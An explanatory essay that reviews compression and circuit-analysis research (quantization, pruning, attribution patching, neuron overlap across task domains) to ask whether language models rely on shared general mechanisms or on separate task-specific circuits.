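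Some long answers, however, lost little quality. Removing a single layer often ruined performance in mathematics and programming but usually had little effect on news summaries. In Mekala and colleagues' study, scores for biographies fell by about 2 points or less with 4-bit quantization. One wrong step can make a whole calculation wrong, whereas a biography with one false claim still earns credit for the true ones.

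The same study found much larger losses on some tasks with long inputs and short answers. One 4-bit method lowered accuracy on finding hidden details by 14 points in widely used languages other than English. The losses also depended heavily on the model. With this method, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points across the languages tested, while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6. Such a large difference between two models of similar size suggests that difficulty alone does not determine the order of loss.

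### Looking for crossed scores

Two abilities are more clearly separate when one damaged copy of a model does better on a test of the first ability and another copy does better on a test of the second. Most pairs of compression methods don't show this pattern. In the table, the 4-bit copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B beat the pruned copies on every test, so the pruned copies may just be more damaged overall.

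The 70-billion-parameter model comes closer. Its pruned copy scored 23.3 percent on AIME and 6.7 percent on MuSiQue, while its 3-bit copy scored 46.7 and 4.7 percent. The pruned copy was therefore worse at mathematics but slightly better at facts, though only by two MuSiQue questions out of 100. When Zhang and colleagues used different pruning and 3-bit methods, the 3-bit copy was better on both tests.

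These scores also weaken their conclusion that pruning harms knowledge more than quantization does. The conclusion holds if we compare 50 percent pruning with 4-bit quantization, which hardly affected AIME scores either. At 3 bits, quantization lowered MuSiQue scores about as much as pruning did.

Mekala and colleagues' averages show a more promising crossover. FP8, an 8-bit method, left the retrieval of details from long inputs almost intact but lowered by 1.8 points the share of instructions that models followed when writing a story. GPTQ, a 4-bit method, harmed retrieval but raised the story score by 0.8 points. The differences are small, and averages over five models can show a crossover even if no single model's scores do. FP8 also ran on different hardware.

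*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found another possible crossover. Of three 4-bit methods, AutoRound best preserved answer accuracy, while the other two more often preserved the language the model reasoned in. Even if this result is reliable, keeping to one language is closer to a habit than to the abilities that benchmarks measure.

Single dissociations are easier to find. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing attention heads that seemed redundant for a benchmark made models recite much less of their training text, while their benchmark scores held up. But a model might recite less after almost any damage. Removing random heads from GPT-2 XL reduced recitation even further, but raised its perplexity from 10 to 147.

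### What a proper test would need

The order in which abilities fail is equally compatible with a unified mechanism and with the ten sealed modules. If a unified mechanism were damaged, the tasks that demand the most of it would fail first. If every module lost half its weights, the one whose task took the most steps could fail first, even though no module depended on another.

The order in which abilities decline also depends on how engineers choose what to remove. Pruning methods use a sample of text, called calibration data, to estimate which weights matter least. When von Rad and colleagues replaced ordinary web text with mathematics and science questions, the pruned Llama model's score on school mathematics rose from 36.9 to 55 percent, while its knowledge scores held up. This suggests that the two abilities depend on partly different weights. But if the problems took five steps, success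 per step would have risen only from 82 to 89 percent, and a multiple-choice test might barely show a change that small.

Varying the calibration data could provide a much better test. Researchers could prune copies of one model, using mathematics for one, factual text for another and Swahili for a third, and adjust the pruning until all the copies predicted ordinary text equally badly. They would then test each copy on one-step and multi-step questions in every subject, all without answer options and equally hard for the original model. If the mathematics copy was best at mathematics and the factual copy best at facts, even on one-step questions, a single damaged mechanism could not explain both results.

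The multi-step questions would test whether accumulating errors explain the decline. If they do, a copy that gets 98 percent of one-step questions right should get about 82 percent of ten-step questions right. If it did much worse, the damage probably also affected something else, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Researchers would also have to count unfinished answers separately and sample several answers to each question, to avoid mistaking a suppressed answer for a lost fact.

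All this requires more questions than most compression studies use. Distinguishing the two-point difference on MuSiQue from chance would take about 1,000 questions per copy. Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 questions from a set of 1,000, so they could check that part of the crossover by using the full set.

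## Whether different tasks use the same circuits

Compression damages most of a network at once, so it can show which abilities fail first but not which parts each ability depends on. In circuit analysis, researchers find the small set of parts that causally supports a model's answers on one task, do the same for a second task, and count the parts the two sets share.

### How attribution patching works

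The direct way to find a circuit is to change the activity of one neuron, see whether the answer changes, and repeat for every neuron. Large models have millions of neurons, so this would take millions of runs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two runs and one backward pass, a calculation that works back from the answer through the layers.

The method uses pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =":

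1. Run the model on both prompts and record the activity of every neuron.
2. Measure how strongly the model prefers 101 to 102 after the first prompt.
3. Calculate each neuron's gradient, which is how much this preference would change per unit of extra activity in that neuron.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference in the neuron's activity between the two prompts.

*attribution = (activity on original prompt − activity on alternative prompt) × gradient*

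The result estimates how much the preference for 101 would fall if the neuron behaved as it does on the other prompt. Here are three invented neurons:

| Neuron | Original | Alternative | Difference | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Neuron A responds to the changed digit and affects the answer. Neuron B responds to it too, but nothing later in the model uses its output. Neuron C has the largest gradient of the three, but it is equally active on both prompts, so its attribution is zero even if the model couldn't add without it.

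The estimate also assumes that a neuron's effect is linear. Suppose the preference rises one for one with a neuron's activity up to 2 and then stays level. Lowering the activity from 3 to 0 would reduce the preference by 2, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the attribution is zero. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over points between the two prompts. Here the gradient is 1 for two thirds of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying that by the change in activity, 3, gives the correct answer, 2.

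Researchers then keep the parts with the highest attributions as the task's circuit. They usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index:

*overlap = parts in both circuits / parts in either circuit*

If two circuits have 2,000 neurons each and share 457, the overlap is 457/3,543, or 12.9 percent, and about 23 percent of each circuit's neurons also belong to the other.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

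*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by a group at MIT, applied this method to 46 tasks. Eight tested grammar and word meaning, and 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code). Nine were about the physical world, such as whether charcoal absorbs or reflects light, and nine were about people, such as how someone feels after winning or losing a competition. These four domains correspond to separate networks in the human brain.

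The six models came from four families and had 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the group kept the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest attributions, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons. It then gave those neurons their values from the alternative prompt while the model worked on a different task:

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
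|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
| All pairs of tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

The damage stayed mostly within one domain, so these neurons look more like parts that only some tasks share than like a bottleneck. This was clearest for the language neurons. Replacing them hardly affected reasoning, so the model evidently doesn't need its most important grammar neurons to read a physics question. Replacing the neurons for other domains lowered language scores by only 0.4 points.

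The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. If all four domains counted equally, the average drop within a domain would be about 19 points instead of 25.9. For social reasoning, the difference between the drops within and across domains was not statistically significant.

Arithmetic, logic and code tasks do seem to share many neurons, which is a limited kind of generality. A model with better versions of those neurons might improve at both mathematics and programming, which benchmark tables cover heavily. But some of the overlap exists simply because several of the code tasks ask what a short program prints, and the model has to do arithmetic to find out.

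The overlap between domains is small but well above chance, so their circuits are not fully separate. With circuits of 2,000 neurons, an overlap of 3.0 percent means about 117 shared neurons. Two random sets of that size, drawn from two million neurons, would share about two.

The pattern of overlaps was similar in all six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between pairs of models. Models can differ in their internal organisation, but these six apparently group their tasks in much the same way. This is relevant to ergodicity, which requires the models to be homogeneous.

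### Whether the domains come from the wording

Tasks in one domain also use similar words, which might be enough to produce the overlaps. The MIT group therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a model with only 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both prompts in a pair right 77 percent of the time on the language tasks, but only 3 to 9 percent of the time on the three kinds of reasoning. Those reasoning scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts.

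In GPT-2, circuits for tasks in the same domain overlapped 2.7 times as much as circuits for tasks in different domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6. The separation between kinds of reasoning therefore seems to depend on the model being able to do the reasoning, not just on the prompts.

Similar wording may still explain some of the overlap. When the group sorted the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap, the clusters matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Clusters based on sentence similarity scored 0.39. The link between domain and overlap remained significant after the group controlled for sentence similarity, but its coefficient was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 after controls for simpler measures such as shared vocabulary. Seven of the nine physical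 tasks also use the same template, with two solved examples before the question, so some of their overlap may come from the format.

### Attention heads that two tasks share

The best-known evidence for reuse comes from an earlier paper, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model is told that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave someone a ring, and it has to predict "Matthew". In the other, it is given a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one of them.

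In the name task, some attention heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. Others then pass on a signal that steers later heads away from that name, and those heads copy the remaining name into the answer. The colour task works similarly, except that the signal steers the copying heads towards the right colour. The two circuits shared 25 of their combined 32 heads, or 78 percent.

Merullo and colleagues chose the tasks because both seemed to require copying one of several options from the prompt. Their result is good evidence for a reusable copying mechanism, but copying is much narrower than general ability. They also point out that tasks don't always share circuits, since the circuit for choosing a year later than the one in the prompt looks completely different.

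The two tasks share most of a circuit, but GPT-2 Medium scored very differently on them. It preferred the right name every time but chose the right colour only 49.6 percent of the time. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four attention heads so that the colour circuit behaved more like the name circuit, accuracy on colours rose to 93.7 percent. A few parts that work badly on one task can therefore keep its score low even when the shared parts work well.

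This is compatible with the results from MIT because Merullo and colleagues traced circuits only through attention heads, while the MIT group examined only neurons. Tasks could use the same heads to move information and different neurons to process it.

### Whole blocks or single neurons

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of whole components (attention heads and entire blocks of neurons) with circuits made of single neurons. They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, copying colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. A component or neuron belonged to a task's circuit if it was in the top 10 percent on at least half of 1,000 examples.

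The two kinds of circuit gave nearly opposite results. This table uses integrated gradients, and the last row is how much more a task suffered when Li and Subramani removed its own circuit instead of another task's:

| | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's circuit that the task's circuit covers | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Overlap between different tasks | 0.56 | Near zero for most pairs |
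| Extra harm from removing a task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

A model's circuits for addition and science questions share most of their components but use different neurons within them. This is possible because a block contains thousands of neurons. If addition uses 100 neurons in a block and science questions use another 100, the two tasks overlap completely when measured by block but share no neurons. Even the company's ten sealed modules would overlap completely in an analysis of whole layers if each module had a few neurons in every layer.

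The small number of blocks also raises the overlap between components. Gemma 2 2B has 26 blocks and 208 attention heads, so 10 percent of its components is about 23. In Li and Subramani's results for the Gemma models, blocks made up more than 90 percent of a circuit. If two circuits each contained 23 of the 26 blocks, they would share at least 20, an overlap of 0.77, whatever the tasks were.

The measured overlap depends on the method as much as on the unit. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different measure of influence. For the same task, the component circuits from the two methods overlapped by only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for different tasks with a single method. A researcher comparing an addition circuit from one study with a science circuit from another might therefore conclude that the tasks had little in common, when most of the difference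 came from the methods.

Neuron circuits have a different weakness, which is that the neurons that recur across a task's examples make up only about 4 percent of the circuit for any one example. The model apparently uses many different neurons for different sums. The MIT group added up attributions over all of a task's examples, which favours neurons that matter on average. Comparing two circuits for the same task, each built from a different half of the examples, would show how much overlap to expect when the task doesn't change.

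In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were blocks of neurons and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two picked out relevant words whatever the task. These heads could plausibly be general machinery, but it would take more work to find out what the 14 blocks do.

Li and Subramani note that earlier studies treated shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. In 2024, for example, Lan and colleagues found that related tasks about continuing sequences rely on a shared sub-circuit, and in 2025 Mondorf and colleagues found that circuits for similar string edits overlap and can be combined. But two tasks can also share a component because every task needs it. To distinguish these cases, Li and Subramani removed only the components that one task used and another didn't. Doing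 this for addition cut the model's accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on other tasks. For the other five tasks, it harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

### Grammar, facts and reasoning

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used another unit, the connections between components. Their circuits for ten tasks in five models contained only 0.7 to 3 percent of all connections on average. The five formal tasks tested grammar and word meaning, and the five functional tasks tested facts, reasoning, and keeping track of people and objects.

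To be sure that a circuit was large enough, they ran the model on one prompt while every connection outside the circuit carried its values from the alternative prompt. They then calculated how much of the model's performance survived:

*faithfulness = (circuit − alternative)/(whole model − alternative)*

Suppose the whole model scores the right verb 0.8 above the wrong one, but 0.6 below it on the alternative prompt. A circuit that scores the right verb 0.59 above the wrong one then has a faithfulness of (0.59 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6), or 0.85, the minimum that Hanna and colleagues accepted.

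The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one. So the models had no single circuit for grammar or for all tasks. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital. The name task, the colour task and a task about which box contains an object overlapped by 0.27 on average. This is well below the 78 percent in GPT-2 Medium, but the models and units were different.

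Two circuits can also have low overlap when one contains the other. If a circuit with 0.7 percent of the connections lies entirely within one that has 3 percent, their overlap is only 0.23. Hanna and colleagues therefore checked what share of each circuit the others contained, and found that functional circuits did not generally include formal ones.

The researchers also ran each circuit on the other tasks. A formal circuit typically recovered 11 percent of the model's performance on another formal task, but only about 1 to 5 percent on a different kind of task. Functional circuits recovered 14 percent on other functional tasks. These results support some separation between grammar and the other kinds of task, but all the figures are low, and even two tasks of the same kind mostly need different connections.

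The evidence for a common mechanism within formal reasoning is also weaker here. In Llama 3 8B, the circuits for simple arithmetic and for choosing a later year did not overlap especially much, although both tasks involve comparing or combining numbers.

Every circuit included every block of neurons in the model. The connections shared by all ten tasks ran mostly between these blocks and appeared at all depths, so they can't be only an early stage for processing the prompt. Hanna and colleagues call this shared structure an "MLP backbone" because the blocks are known as multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Removing it shrank the circuits by at least half but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

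### How many neurons to count

The MIT group's result also depends on where it drew the line. The last column gives the overlap between two random sets of the same size:

| Neurons kept per task | Within domains | Between domains | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Among the top 0.05 percent of neurons, overlap is more than five times higher within domains than between them, but among the top 5 percent it is only 1.4 times higher. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but random sets overlap too little for chance to explain all of the 10.2 percent overlap. Neurons that matter a little to a task are much more likely to serve other domains too than the neurons that matter most, which are fairly specialised.

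Replacing the top 0.1 percent of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy by 18.3 points within domains and by about 2 points in other domains. Replacing the top 5 percent lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The larger drop in other domains might mean that many weakly involved neurons form a general mechanism, or it might come from more severe damage, since the lesion was 50 times larger. Testing a random lesion that did equal harm to text prediction would help decide between these explanations.

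### Machinery that a contrast cancels

Neuron C in the invented example would be missing from any circuit based on that pair of prompts. The same could happen to a mechanism that recognises a question, keeps the important words available and prepares an answer in the right format. It would do the same work for 86 + 15 as for 86 + 16, and for a won competition as for a lost one. Subtracting one prompt's activity from the other's would cancel out the mechanism's activity, so it would not appear in any task's circuit, even if every task depended on it.

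The MIT group's main lesion would miss it too, because replacing neuron C's activity of 5.0 with its activity on the alternative prompt, which is also 5.0, changes nothing. In Qwen2.5-32B, the group also set neurons to zero or to their average, with similar results, but only for neurons it had selected using the contrast.

Hanna and colleagues describe the same effect in brain research. The parts of the visual system needed for reading respond equally to sentences and to made-up words, so comparing the two leaves those parts out. This helps researchers who are looking for language areas, but it is a serious problem for anyone looking for a general mechanism.

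The method could still detect a general mechanism that stored intermediate results, because the mechanism would hold different values for the two sums and its activity would differ. If the same neurons stored such results for arithmetic, physics and stories about people, they should have appeared in circuits from all three domains. The MIT group might have missed them if they stored the results earlier in the prompt, because it measured activity only at the last position, just before the answer. The group also scored fixed answers, so its tasks do not test any mechanism that a model uses only when it writes out long reasoning.

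Researchers could look for the missing machinery with a broader comparison, for example between solving "86 + 15" and copying it. This would show anything the model uses for solving but not for copying, even if it worked equally well on every sum. It would also pick up parts that only tell the two instructions apart, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with several kinds of task and instruction.

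### Whether neurons are a fair unit

If each neuron does several unrelated jobs, two tasks using the same neurons is only weak evidence that they share a circuit. For years, many researchers believed that networks use the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts because they have more concepts than neurons, an idea known as superposition. Under this theory, arithmetic and physics could use the same neuron for different purposes.

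Recent work suggests that this is less common than researchers thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. It estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of these halves have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says that the figure depends on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation".

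Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, which makes neurons a more reasonable unit for measuring overlap.

Two tasks that use the same neuron don't necessarily depend on the same ability, even if the neuron has one clear function. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the text calls for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it calls for the Gospel writer. Questions about computer security and about the Bible would both use this neuron, but improving it would help only with questions about people or things called John.

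Most tasks also take many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each piece of text to predict it almost as well as before. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even 21.5 percent is more than 200 times the 0.1 percent in the MIT group's circuits. The two measures have different purposes, but a circuit of the most important neurons still leaves out most of what the model needs to work.

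### Separate circuits and correlated scores

The models in these studies are transformers of the same kind as those whose scores on different benchmarks correlate. The neurons that matter most for one domain are mostly different from those that matter most for another, so heavy overlap between them can't be why the scores correlate.

A rough calculation based on Thomson's bonds supports this. If the parts vary independently and matter equally, the correlation between two tests equals the share of parts they have in common. The MIT group's overlaps of 12.9 and 3.0 percent correspond to shares of 23 and 6 percent, which would give correlations of about 0.23 within domains and 0.06 between them. Epoch AI's median correlations between benchmarks were 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. These are much higher, and they depend much less on whether two tests are of the same kind. Epoch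 AI's categories are not the same as the MIT group's domains, but the gaps are too large for that to explain them.

With the top 5 percent of neurons, the expected correlations are 0.25 and 0.19. Their ratio is close to Epoch AI's, but both are still far too low to match, so something else must account for most of the correlation. Training may improve separate parts together, as the scale view holds. Or the tasks may depend on shared components that these methods miss or count only as whole blocks, such as the attention heads, the backbone, or parts that a contrast cancels.

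The backbone and the 17 common components are the best candidates for a bottleneck so far. To explain the general factor, they would also have to work better in some models than in others, and these studies did not test that.

Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by measuring both on the same tasks. For each pair of the MIT group's 46 tasks, they could calculate the overlap between circuits and the correlation between scores across many models of similar size. If pairs with more neurons in common also had more strongly correlated scores, even after controlling for similar wording, shared neurons would explain some of the factor. If the correlations were equally high for all pairs, the cause would be more general than those circuits. This would take far more than six models. It would also take harder versions of the tasks, because the six models averaged more than 80 percent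 in every domain, which left little room for their scores to differ.
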